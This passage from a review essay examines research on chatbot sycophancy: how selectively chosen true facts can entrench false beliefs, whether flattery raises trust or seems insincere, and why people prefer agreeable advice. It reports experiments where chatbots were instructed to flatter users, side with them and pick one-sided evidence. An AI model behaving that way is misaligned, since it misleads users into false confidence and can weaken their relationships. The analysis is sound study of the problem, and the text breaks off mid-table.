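The comparison also doesn't show which chatbot changed people's views. A gap between supportive and opposing facts could mean that supportive facts make views more extreme, that opposing facts moderate them, or both. The figures of 2.68 and −2.28 points suggest both, about equally, but they probably come from the first experiment. Similarly, two chatbots without facts could produce equal results because neither has an effect or because both make people more extreme. People might well hold their views more strongly after a chatbot disagrees with them without giving an argument.

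The sycophantic chatbot that gave facts also took the user's side. The experiment therefore shows that siding with the user makes more difference when it comes with facts, but it does not show how one-sided facts would affect users who were never told they were right.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) comes closer to testing this, with a 2×2 design. People saw search results that either favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, along with a message that was either neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes to the policy, and sycophancy had a smaller but significant effect of its own. This fits the finding that facts matter more for opinions, but it suggests that the manner of a reply also has some effect.

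However, the slant was for or against the policy, not the participant's existing opinion. The researchers chose ranked-choice voting because it is not well known, and people who had already come across it were less affected by both the slant and the sycophancy. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people form new opinions than about how their existing opinions become more extreme.

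### How true facts can support a false belief

Batista and Griffiths begin with an ideal learner, who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The learner has no wish to be right and does not ignore unwelcome evidence. The learner's only mistake is assuming that the chatbot picks its evidence without regard to what the learner thinks.

Suppose a town has made its buses free, and a user wants to know whether this has helped local shops. If it has, 80% of shops will report higher takings, and if it hasn't, 20% will. The user thinks there's a 70% chance that the free buses have helped, but in fact they haven't. The user asks a chatbot, which passes on one shop's report at a time.

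A report of higher takings is four times as likely if the buses have helped as if they haven't (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4). By Bayes' rule, such a report multiplies the odds that they have helped by four, from 7:3 to 28:3, so the user's belief rises from 70% to 90.3%. A report of no increase divides the original odds by four, to 7:12, and the belief falls to 36.8%.

An impartial chatbot picks shops at random, so four in five of its reports show no increase. After five reports, four of which show no increase, the user thinks it only 3.5% likely that the buses have helped.

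A sycophantic chatbot finds out which hypothesis the user favours, then picks reports in the proportions that hypothesis predicts. If the user says the buses have helped, four in five of the reports it picks show higher takings. It can do this using only true reports, because a fifth of the town's shops are doing better. But after five reports chosen this way, the user is 99.3% sure that the buses have helped, which is false.

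Batista and Griffiths assume that people state each hypothesis with a probability equal to their confidence in it. Out of 1,000 users who are 70% sure that the buses have helped, 700 tell the chatbot that they have and 300 say that they haven't. The table shows what happens after one report.

| What the user says | Users | Hear of higher takings (belief becomes 90.3%) | Hear of no increase (belief becomes 36.8%) | Average belief afterwards |
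|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buses have helped | 700 | 560 | 140 | 79.6% |
| The buses haven't helped | 300 | 60 | 240 | 47.5% |
| All users | 1,000 | 620 | 380 | 70.0% |

Those who said that the buses have helped and those who said the opposite are now both more convinced of their views, but the average belief has not changed. With an impartial chatbot, the average would have fallen to 47.5%, which is closer to the truth.

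The result holds for any number of hypotheses and any kind of evidence. Let p(h) be the learner's belief in a hypothesis h, and let h* be the hypothesis the learner states. The chatbot draws a fact d from p(d | h\*), the distribution of facts that h* predicts. The learner's new belief in h is

p(h | d) = p(d | h) · p(h) ÷ Σ p(d | h′) · p(h′)

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. To find the average new belief, multiply this by the probability that the chatbot supplies d, and add up the results for every possible d. Since the learner states h* with probability p(h\*), the probability of d is Σ p(d | h\*) · p(h\*), which is the same sum as the denominator above. The two cancel, leaving p(d | h) · p(h). Adding this up over every d gives p(h), which is the belief the learner started with.

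The calculation doesn't depend on the truth, so the average would also stay at 70% if the buses had helped. An impartial chatbot instead draws its facts from the true distribution, so nothing cancels. The learner's belief then converges on whichever hypothesis best predicts the facts.

If the conversations continue and users restate their views each time, the average stays at 70% but individual beliefs drift towards the extremes. Eventually about 700 of the 1,000 users are almost certain that the buses have helped and about 300 are almost certain that they haven't, so everyone is more confident even though the group as a whole has learned nothing.

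The same arithmetic may help explain why the effects on political opinions were small, since people with firm views on abortion have little room to become more certain. A report of higher takings raises a 70% belief by 20 points but a 95% belief by less than 4.

The example makes the generous assumption that the sycophantic chatbot can always find a true report of the kind it needs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot with less choice. In each round it has only two facts available, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of being misleading. An impartial chatbot passes on a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that must be truthful can please a user who holds the false belief whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 1 −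 0.6² = 64% of the time. With three facts, it would be 78%.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several levels of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false belief. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made this less common but did not prevent it. Making the user aware that the chatbot might be sycophantic did not prevent it either, because a user who suspects bias still has to work out from the replies how much there is. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numbers for the simulations rather than estimating them from real conversations, so the results show that selected facts can mislead a careful reasoner, but not how often this happens.

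### Guessing a rule

To test whether people behave as the theory predicts, Batista and Griffiths adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 task, in which participants see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. In Wason's version, participants test their guesses by proposing more sequences, and they tend to propose ones that fit their current guess. Batista and Griffiths had a chatbot supply the sequences instead, so participants' own choice of tests could not mislead them.

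The rule was that all three numbers must be even. Someone who sees 2-4-6 might guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the sequence fits both the guess and the real rule, so it cannot reveal the mistake. The sequence 2-8-14 also follows the real rule but refutes the guess.

The researchers randomly assigned 557 participants to one of five versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100.

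| Condition | Instructions to the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Sequence | Use a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Rule Disconfirming | Choose sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | Validate the participant enthusiastically, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% | Below +9.5 |
| Rule Confirming | Choose sequences that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
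| Default GPT | Run the game, with no instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Consistent with the theory, people became more confident when the sequences fitted their guesses and much less confident when the sequences were random. Selected evidence also made people surer of wrong answers. Among those who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the Rule Confirming condition and fell by 15.8 in the Rule Disconfirming condition.

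The evidence on discovery is more mixed. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming sequences than with disconfirming ones, but the difference between 8.4% and 14.1% was not significant. The large difference was between random sequences and all the other conditions. A sequence that contradicts "increases by 2" can still rise in equal steps, like 2-8-14, and so suggest another rule that is too narrow. Random sequences break many such patterns at once. In the theory, too, the impartial chatbot ignores the user's guess rather than arguing against it.

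More people dropped out of the Random Sequence condition, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the Rule Confirming condition. Even if a sixth of the group had left and all of them would have failed to find the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 25%, four times the rate for the unprompted chatbot.

The unprompted chatbot raised confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths also call their discovery rates statistically equivalent, but this is a weak claim because they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, so 6% and 17% would qualify. The confidence result contrasts with the gun control experiment, in which unprompted GPT-4o did not make people significantly more extreme. Developers have much more reason to train their models to be balanced about politics than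 about number sequences.

Tone could have differed between the conditions, because Batista and Griffiths specified which sequences the chatbot should show in three of the prompts but did not fix the wording around them. A chatbot confirming someone's guess may also sound more encouraging, which could have contributed to the rise in confidence. Tone is less likely to explain why so few people found the rule, since encouragement doesn't hide that 8-10-12 fits several rules.

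In the Agreeable condition, the chatbot was told to make participants feel intelligent and correct. About twice as many participants found the rule in this condition as with the unprompted chatbot. With around 100 people in each group, the difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that additional validation made discovery harder. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of validation, because the instruction to validate people could also have changed which sequences the chatbot chose.

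### A verdict and a selection of evidence

A chatbot that endorses a user's view usually says the user is right and selects evidence that makes this look justified, but it can do either alone. It can say "You're right" without giving any evidence, or it can present the sequence 8-10-12, which is evidence for the guess "increases by 2," without saying whether the guess is correct.

The experiments differ in which part they varied.

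| Comparison | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, chatbots without facts | Varied, together with validation | None supplied |
| Rathje and colleagues, chatbots with facts | Varied | Varied together with the verdict |
| Batista and Griffiths, confirming, disconfirming and random sequences | Left to the model | Varied |
| Batista and Griffiths, Agreeable and Default GPT | Varied, together with validation | Left to the model |
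| *AI-Supported Information Seeking* | Varied only as part of a sycophantic tone, if at all | Varied, for or against a policy |
| Naveed and Fain | Varied, together with tone | Varied together with the verdict |

The case that selected facts make opinions more extreme is fairly strong because quite different methods support it: a proof, a number game and two experiments on political attitudes. The case that validation has no effect on opinions is weaker. It rests mainly on a single experiment's results for chatbots that gave no facts, and that experiment might have missed a small effect. Slanted evidence also does not always strengthen people's initial views. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice favouring people's initial leanings moved their choices away from those leanings on average.

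These findings may not carry over to personal conflicts. A chatbot discussing healthcare can draw on many facts that the user has never heard, but when it discusses a quarrel, it has only the user's account. It has few new facts to select, although it can still choose whether to raise the other person's point of view. Users describing a quarrel often lack a judgment about whether they behaved badly, and the chatbot's verdict supplies one, so the verdict could matter more for perceived rightness than for opinions about gun control. The study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues cannot settle this, because its endorsing replies contained both a verdict and reasons for it.

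## Does praise raise trust, or does it look insincere?

Praise can raise trust or look insincere, and the effect seems to depend on whether the AI also agrees with the user. Praise makes a chatbot feel more like a person, and people tend to trust it more when it feels that way. But when a chatbot adopts a user's opinion and then compliments the user on holding it, the praise can look like an attempt to please. The main evidence comes from *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, in which Sun and Wang varied praise and agreement independently. Their study provides stronger evidence about how sincere a chatbot seems than about how much people trust it.

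### Computers that flatter

The idea that people respond well to empty praise from a machine predates today's chatbots. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. One group received praise that appeared to reflect how well they were doing, a second received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received generic feedback. Compared with people who received generic feedback, those who received the empty praise were in a better mood, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more favourably. People who received the apparently sincere praise reacted in much the same way.

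Nass and Yen, in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, add that participants considered the flattering computer as smart as the accurate one, although the researchers had told them that it could not evaluate anybody. From this, they advise praising people in everyday life even when unsure that the praise is accurate. Research on selling found a similar effect. The American Marketing Association reports in *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* that people who received insincere compliments felt better about themselves and the store, even when they recognised the insincerity.

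These results led researchers to expect that flattery from a computer would work about as well as flattery from a person, and that recognizing it would offer little protection. But Fogg and Nass had only about 14 people per group, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between sincere praise and flattery extends nearly 0.8 standard deviations either side of the estimate. Insincerity could therefore have made praise considerably less effective without the experiment detecting it. The outcomes they measured also don't show whether participants believed what the computer told them.

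Eun-Ju Lee tested how praise affects trust in a computer, using a trivia game in which participants knew that the computer might give wrong answers. Some received only factual feedback, and others also received praise for their performance. According to the abstract that Hazel (2008) reproduces in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes*, praise improved people's impressions of the computer only among women, and only when it came as text with a cartoon character instead of as synthetic speech. Praise also made participants more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less willing to follow its suggestions.

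A later trivia experiment, *How speech type and users’ cognitive style affect social responses to computers* (2010), compared synthetic speech with a recorded human voice. Participants rated the computer more favourably and followed more of its suggestions when it used the human voice, but the voice did not strengthen the effect of flattery. A human-sounding voice and flattery are therefore separate features, though a friendly chatbot often has both.

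### Praise and agreement, varied separately

Experiments in which a computer comments on trivia answers can test the effect of praise, but not the effect of a computer changing its opinion to agree with the user. To study both, Sun and Wang had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. They chose the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided in a pretest (45% positive, 40% negative). Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Its behavior after that depended on its instructions.

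| Feature | Version | Instructions to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Adapting | Work out the user's view and support it, giving a supporter only the benefits and a sceptic only the risks |
| Stance | Balanced | Present both benefits and drawbacks throughout, whatever the user thinks |
| Demeanor | Complimentary | Be warm and encouraging, use conversational language, and praise the user ("That's an excellent point!") |
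| Demeanor | Neutral | Be professional and concise, and avoid emotion, praise and validation |

Each feature combines several parts of a reply. The adapting chatbot endorses the user's opinion and selects evidence for it. The complimentary chatbot is warm, informal and flattering, and its instructions include an endorsement, "You're absolutely right!", as an example phrase. In a sample conversation, the complimentary, balanced chatbot tells a sceptic that they are "absolutely right" about the value of human judgment, then describes systems that combine such judgment with AI. Participants also noticed only a small difference between the two demeanors.

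After the conversation, participants rated how artificial and insincere the chatbot seemed, and whether it was pretending to please. Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to make a scale of perceived authenticity from 1 to 7, where a high score means the chatbot seemed genuine.

| | Balanced | Adapting | Effect of adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 | +0.38 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 | −0.48 |
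| Effect of compliments | +0.32 | −0.54 | |

Compliments made the balanced chatbot seem more genuine and the adapting chatbot seem less genuine. This interaction is −0.48 − 0.38 = −0.86 points (p = .033). The main effect of adapting is close to zero (−0.05, p = .81) because its effects in the two demeanors nearly cancel out.

The differences between individual chatbots are less certain. Sun and Wang call the drop of 0.48 significant, but their published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.04 to 0.08. For the rise of 0.38, the interval is about −0.19 to 0.95. Both intervals include zero, so the evidence that praise and agreement interact is stronger than the evidence that either version of the adapting chatbot differed from its balanced counterpart. All four averages lie within half a point of the middle of the scale, so on average people found no version especially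 genuine or fake.

Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but look for a motive when they get several. Someone who hears "I agree" may conclude that they made a good argument, but if the speaker adds "and what a brilliant perspective", they may wonder what the speaker wants. The result in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* is similar, since warmth seemed to raise moral trust in a critical reply but not in an endorsing one.

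The set-up may have made the adapting chatbot look more suspicious than it would in ordinary use. It gave a balanced overview, then sided with the user as soon as they stated an opinion. When the user states an opinion first, a chatbot can agree without visibly changing its position.

### From manner to trust

Sun and Wang measured three kinds of trust. Cognitive trust, which is close to performance trust, is the belief that the chatbot is reliable, informed and expert. Affective trust is a feeling of care or attachment, such as expecting to feel a loss if the chatbot were no longer available. The third is the intention to keep using the chatbot and recommend it.

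They proposed that agreement and praise affect trust in different ways. Agreement works through psychological reactance, the irritation and urge to find fault that people feel when someone seems to be pressing them to change their mind. Reactance averaged 2.09 with the adapting chatbot and 2.75 with the balanced one (p = .004), and demeanor had no significant effect on it. Praise works through social presence, the sense of being in contact with somebody, which averaged 4.10 with the complimentary chatbot and 3.56 with the neutral one (p = .01).

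A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate variable, such as reactance. It multiplies the change in reactance that adapting causes by the difference in trust associated with each additional point of reactance. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals. The last row shows how much compliments change adapting's effect on trust through authenticity.

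| Route | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting, through lower reactance | 0.25 (0.08 to 0.42) | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Compliments, through social presence | 0.16 (0.03 to 0.32) | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.50) | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.36) |
| Change in the authenticity route when compliments are added | −0.16 (−0.37 to −0.01) | −0.14 (−0.20 to −0.05) | −0.12 (−0.24 to −0.05) |

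Sun and Wang report significant mediation through reactance for all three kinds of trust, but the interval for affective trust includes zero. The weaker evidence for affective trust makes sense, because a chatbot that doesn't annoy people may seem more reliable without making them feel attached to it.

Two intervals in the last row also look too narrow. The published standard error for both affective trust and intention to use is 0.08, which would normally give a 95% interval about 0.31 wide, but the printed intervals are 0.15 and 0.19 wide. If the standard errors are right, both intervals would include zero at the usual width. The figures for cognitive trust are consistent with each other, but the interval barely excludes zero.

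The bigger problem is that Sun and Wang don't report a direct test of whether praise and agreement interact in their effect on trust, or the average trust in each of the four chatbots. In their statistical model, demeanor can change how adapting affects authenticity, and authenticity is then linked to trust. The model has no term for any other way the combination might affect trust. Their summary that complimentary chatbots lose trust by adapting is therefore an inference from the authenticity ratings.

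The paper's own estimates suggest a different conclusion. Dividing −0.16 by the authenticity interaction of −0.86 gives about 0.19 points of cognitive trust for each point of authenticity. At that rate, adapting lowered trust in the complimentary chatbot by about 0.09 points through lower authenticity, but raised it by 0.25 through lower reactance. For the neutral chatbot, both routes raised trust, by about 0.07 and 0.25 points. These figures are rough because the routes overlap and the estimates come from separate models. Even so, they imply that a flattering chatbot that agrees with users loses some of the trust gained by agreeing, but is still trusted more than a flattering chatbot that stays balanced.

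The link between each of these feelings and trust is also only a correlation. Sun and Wang randomly assigned the chatbots, but they could not randomly assign participants' feelings of irritation, presence or sincerity. A participant who found the chatbot well informed might have rated it as less irritating and more sincere for that reason.

### Five degrees of validation

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau found that trust rose with a little validation and fell with a lot, as we would expect if people become suspicious when friendly signals pile up. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies to conflicts at work and in private life at five levels of validation. After excluding people who failed attention checks, they had ratings from 501 people for the private conflicts and 502 for the work conflicts. The replies in the table to the quarrel about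 the cancelled house move are invented.

| Level | Tone | Position on the user's view | In a reply about the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Corrective, challenging | Questions it | "Cancelling so late let your friend down." |
| Neutral | Restrained, impersonal | Takes no side | "You needed rest, and your friend needed help." |
| Affirmative | Polite, mildly warm | Supports it to a limited extent | "Wanting a quiet evening is understandable, though your friend was relying on you." |
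| Sycophantic | Approving, full of praise | Sides with it | "You were right to put yourself first, and you explained it so well." |
| Hyper-sycophantic | Effusive, deferential | Glorifies it | "You were completely right. Few people have your wisdom!" |

Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical level to the neutral or affirmative level, then fell at the two sycophantic levels. The fall was clearest for work conflicts and disagreements about tasks. Warmth, which combined ratings of how warm, friendly and sincere the replies seemed, generally peaked at the affirmative level. But in private relationship conflicts it rose again at the most effusive level, perhaps because someone hurt by a friend wants support more than analysis.

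Yu and Rau cannot show whether the praise or the side-taking reduced trust, because tone and endorsement rise together in their study. No level combines full endorsement with an impersonal tone, or criticism with a warm one. Their six-item scale of perceived sycophancy has the same problem, since it covers both exaggerated praise and siding with the user. A single factor explains 72% of the variation in the answers. This could mean that people see sycophancy as one thing, but the result would be much the same if praise and agreement always increased together in the replies they rated.

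The design may also have made people more suspicious of the effusive replies. The degrees of freedom in the published tests match ten ratings per participant, which would mean that each person rated replies at every level for two conflicts. Gushing praise looks more exaggerated to someone who has just read a measured reply to a similar problem, whereas most chatbot users see only one reply.

These results can be reconciled with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people trusted endorsing replies more. Those experiments compared endorsement with criticism, and Yu and Rau also found that people trusted critical replies less than moderately supportive ones. GPT-4o's ordinary endorsements, which include an occasional compliment, are probably not at the effusive end of the scale.

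Naveed and Fain found that making a model more sycophantic did not significantly raise trust in live conversations. In discussions of policy, trust averaged 4.26 out of 5 for the unprompted version of GPT-5.4-mini and 3.73 for the objective version, an adjusted difference of 0.52 (0.25 to 0.78). The objective version also scored lower for respect and satisfaction, although it was instructed to be respectful. Neither the mildly nor the strongly sycophantic version differed significantly from the unprompted one on any of these ratings. The unprompted version may have left little room for improvement, since it already validated users in 78% of its replies in automated tests on personal questions and opinions, compared with 94% for each sycophantic version. Trust levelled off here rather than falling, perhaps because strong agreement is less conspicuous than glorification.

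People may judge a validating chatbot less favourably when they read someone else's conversation with it than when they take part. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to simulate 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot showed behaviours such as validating the user, claiming emotions or calling the user "my darling". Compared with conversations in which the chatbot had no instructions to behave this way, these companionship behaviours slightly lowered the chatbot's likability and people's cognitive trust in it, both among 628 people in the United States and among 3,646 people in four countries. In the US group, validation alone lowered cognitive trust, as did invalidation, in which the chatbot dismissed or criticised the user.

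The clearest and most consistent losses came from chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user, which goes well beyond a friendly greeting. The estimate for validation is also hard to interpret, since an automated check found some validation in 57% of the conversations that were meant to have none. The raters were also bystanders, and a compliment to someone else does nothing for a bystander's mood, so they had less reason to overlook its insincerity.

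### A partner or an opponent

An assistant can show goodwill towards someone without agreeing with them or praising them. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested the effect of goodwill with money at stake. Each of their 400 participants received ten tokens, worth a penny each, and chose how many to send to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the participant sent, and the other player could return any amount or nothing. Participants who sent tokens were therefore acting on trust, whereas the other experiments used ratings.

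Participants first read a short description of the other player, who was either a human or an AI agent. The description called this player either a "partner" who wanted what was best for the participant or an "opponent" who wanted what was best for themselves. It also rated the player's skill at the game as 1 or 10 out of 10.

| | Self-interested opponent | Well-meaning partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
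| AI agent | 3.47 tokens | 6.32 tokens | 2.85 |
| Human | 4.85 tokens | 6.31 tokens | 1.46 |

Samson and Zaleskiewicz found that warmth affected trust more than competence did, though they had expected the opposite for AI agents. Warmth also affected trust in AI agents more than trust in humans (p = .04 for the interaction). High skill added only 0.67 tokens across AI and human players, but it isn't obvious why skill should reassure anyone in this game, since a skilled opponent might be better at keeping the money.

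The researchers manipulated what they call warmth by telling participants whether the other player's interests matched their own. Participants had good reason to send more tokens when the interests matched. A chatbot that says "Hey, I'm really glad you told me" offers much weaker evidence of goodwill. The experiment therefore shows that people trust an AI more when they believe it is on their side, but not that a friendly style makes them believe it.

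This difference between style and motive helps explain why praise can backfire. Praise normally suggests that the speaker means well. But if it seems designed to please, it suggests that the speaker wants something, and participants in the game trusted an AI least when it appeared to pursue its own aims. On this account, compliments raise trust as long as people read them as a sign of goodwill.

### Agreement in a neutral tone

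The comments that Sun and Wang collected suggest that compliments seem insincere when the chatbot also adapts to the user's view. Among participants who talked to the complimentary, balanced chatbot, several liked being challenged by something that had first acknowledged their view. One was pleased that it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". A compliment is more believable when the chatbot goes on to disagree, because a chatbot designed only to please would have left out the disagreement. Of the roughly 56 participants who talked to the complimentary, adapting chatbot, 26 expressed scepticism about it, and one called it "VERY disingenuous".

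Agreement without compliments gave people less to be sceptical about. One participant who talked to the neutral, adapting chatbot noticed that it was agreeing with him but did not think this was because of its programming. "I think I was making good points," he wrote. He was wrong about the programming, because the chatbot had been instructed to find out his view and support it. He had no way of seeing that it had also been told to leave out the other side. Sun and Wang chose such comments to illustrate themes, so the comments don't show how common this reaction was.

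Earlier work on computers found something similar for personality. Nass and Yen describe an experiment in which people found a computer more intelligent and helpful when it changed its personality to match theirs than when it had matched them from the start. The book explains that adapting to someone is a form of unspoken praise. If so, a neutral chatbot that changes its position to agree with a user also compliments the user, but without flattering words that could arouse suspicion.

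There is only weak evidence that neutral agreement also entrenches opinions the most. Attitudes to self-driving cars did not change significantly on average (p = .397), but a steady average can hide opinions becoming more extreme. Sun and Wang also counted how many people with an initial opinion kept or strengthened it. The share was 72.9% with the neutral, adapting chatbot, 67.9% with the complimentary, adapting one, 60.4% with the complimentary, balanced one and 57.1% with the neutral, balanced one. With about 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap between the first two extends about 18 percentage points either side. The count also includes people whose opinion did not change at all, and the average change was slightly smaller with the adapting chatbots than with the balanced ones.

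The evidence that neutral endorsement is the hardest kind to notice therefore comes mainly from the authenticity ratings and from Cheng and colleagues' finding that people described endorsing and critical AIs as objective about equally often. Whether it is hard to notice matters because everyday chatbots may seldom be effusive enough to make users wary. When Yu and Rau gave 20 real conflicts to ten models from 2026, the average scores for perceived sycophancy were mostly low to moderate. However, language models did the scoring, and their ratings differ somewhat from people's.

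Nobody has yet directly tested whether a neutral tone makes endorsement harder to notice. Sun and Wang came close by asking participants whether the chatbot had seemed to adjust its opinions to match their own. But they report the answers only for adapting chatbots as a whole and balanced chatbots as a whole. Splitting the adapting group by demeanor would show whether people are worse at noticing agreement when it comes without praise.

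## Do people return for the agreement or for feeling understood?

People who prefer a sycophantic chatbot tend to say that it understood them best. But the chatbots tested conveyed understanding and agreement together, so it is hard to know whether people would feel as well understood by one that did not take their side. The main evidence comes from five preregistered studies that Ibrahim and colleagues ran between January and April 2026, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One lasted three weeks and had a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity.

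### Sycophantic, neutral and challenging advice

Ibrahim and colleagues made three chatbots from the same model, GPT-4o. Participants asked them for advice on personal matters such as relationships, careers and habits. The table's replies about the quarrel over the cancelled house move are invented.

| Chatbot | How the researchers produced it | In a reply about the quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | A prompt to agree with the user's views and support them | "It makes sense that the argument upset you. Cancelling was reasonable." |
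| Neutral | A prompt that specifies no stance, then a second pass that removes validating or affirming language | "You wanted an evening at home. Your friend was counting on your help." |
| Challenging | The neutral prompt, plus a hidden exchange in which the user asks the model to point out flaws in their reasoning | "You say you needed rest, but you had agreed to the date. Why cancel so late?" |

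None of the three chatbots was supportive without also endorsing the user. A chatbot like that might say, "It makes sense that the argument upset you, but your friend was relying on you." The second pass would probably delete the first half of that sentence, so the neutral chatbot lost its emotional validation along with its endorsement. It may also have lost some warmth, even though all three chatbots had the same instructions on tone.

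Comparing the sycophantic and neutral chatbots therefore shows the effect of affirmation as a whole, as the researchers intended, but not which part of it people respond to.

### Reasons for choosing the sycophantic style

In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Some rated how important various kinds of support would be from an AI, and others rated the same kinds from someone close to them. People wanted much more emotional support (understanding and care) from someone close to them than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations. The gap was 0.64 for esteem support, which means validation and recognition of one's strengths. The study found no detectable gap for practical information.

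The second study suggests that a sycophantic chatbot provides kinds of support that people seek mainly from each other. Among 391 people who discussed their situation with a chatbot, those who used the sycophantic version rated it higher than users of the neutral version rated theirs on esteem support (by 0.73 standard deviations), emotional support (0.54) and certainty about what to do next (0.39), but not detectably higher on information (0.07). The largest difference was in esteem support, which is closer to praise and endorsement than to sympathy. But emotional support was also rated higher, and the ratings don't show which of the chatbot's sentences caused either difference.

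Another 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%, but it doesn't show which chatbot got which share.

People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say it understood them best. They were also more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people chose the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

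The second half of that conclusion is too strong. All three groups cited useful advice about equally often, so usefulness does not explain why only some people picked the sycophantic chatbot, though it may still have mattered to many of them. In the three-week study, participants also rated their conversations with the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

People may also misjudge their own reasons. Someone who believes they are right could easily describe a chatbot that agrees with them as understanding them. Participants also had nothing at stake in their choice, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann measured demand for sycophantic advice with real incentives.

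### Three weeks of advice

The preference for sycophantic advice matters more because such advice can affect people's other relationships. In a study of 592 people, participants who had a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (by 0.26).

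For the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. After each conversation, they rated how understood they felt, how helpful the conversation was, how they felt afterwards, how certain they were of their perspective and whether they would act on the advice. Every week they also rated how inclined they were to turn to the chatbot for personal advice and, separately, to close friends and family. Other surveys covered their social lives and their views of themselves.

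| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Preference for AI over close friends and family for advice | +0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. People who used the sycophantic chatbot still leaned towards friends and family for advice, but 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people who used the neutral one. Their satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were small and were no larger among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI.

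Participants received payment for their time and a $10 bonus for completing every session, so the study could not measure whether they would have returned without being paid. Dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots.

The rating for feeling understood by the chatbot was the only one that rose over the three weeks, even though neither the sycophantic nor the neutral chatbot had access to earlier conversations. The rating started higher and rose faster with the sycophantic chatbot, but it also rose with the neutral one. So people can come to feel somewhat better understood by a chatbot that does little to affirm them.

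In a mediation analysis, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the sycophantic chatbot's effect on whom people would turn to for advice. Helpfulness accounted for 48% and good mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they must overlap. Someone who feels understood will probably also find the conversation helpful and leave in a better mood, and the analysis can't show which of these came first.

Certainty, by contrast, did not account for the effect. That is some evidence against the idea that people prefer a sycophantic chatbot because it convinces them they are right. The evidence is weak, though, because people can enjoy hearing that they are right without becoming more certain of it.

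Ibrahim and colleagues argue that social satisfaction was lower because friends seem less satisfying in comparison with a chatbot that makes people feel understood without any effort. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

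The advice itself might also explain the difference. The sycophantic chatbot gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the others, and participants said they were more likely to act on it. Following such advice could make time with a friend less pleasant. The difference could even arise because the neutral chatbot's advice improved people's social lives.

In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested whether talking to a sycophantic chatbot makes people think worse of the others involved. A single conversation with it did not increase blame of the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral chatbot. This is a reason to doubt Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that sycophantic AI makes people less willing to apologise by narrowing their attention to themselves.

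### Being heard and being agreed with

Research on conversations between people comes closer to separating understanding from agreement. In *Listening Across the Divide*, Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026) asked 492 people to recall a conversation in which the other person had listened either very well or moderately well, and had either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants rated the quality of the listening from 1 to 9.

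| | Moderate listening | High-quality listening | Effect of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
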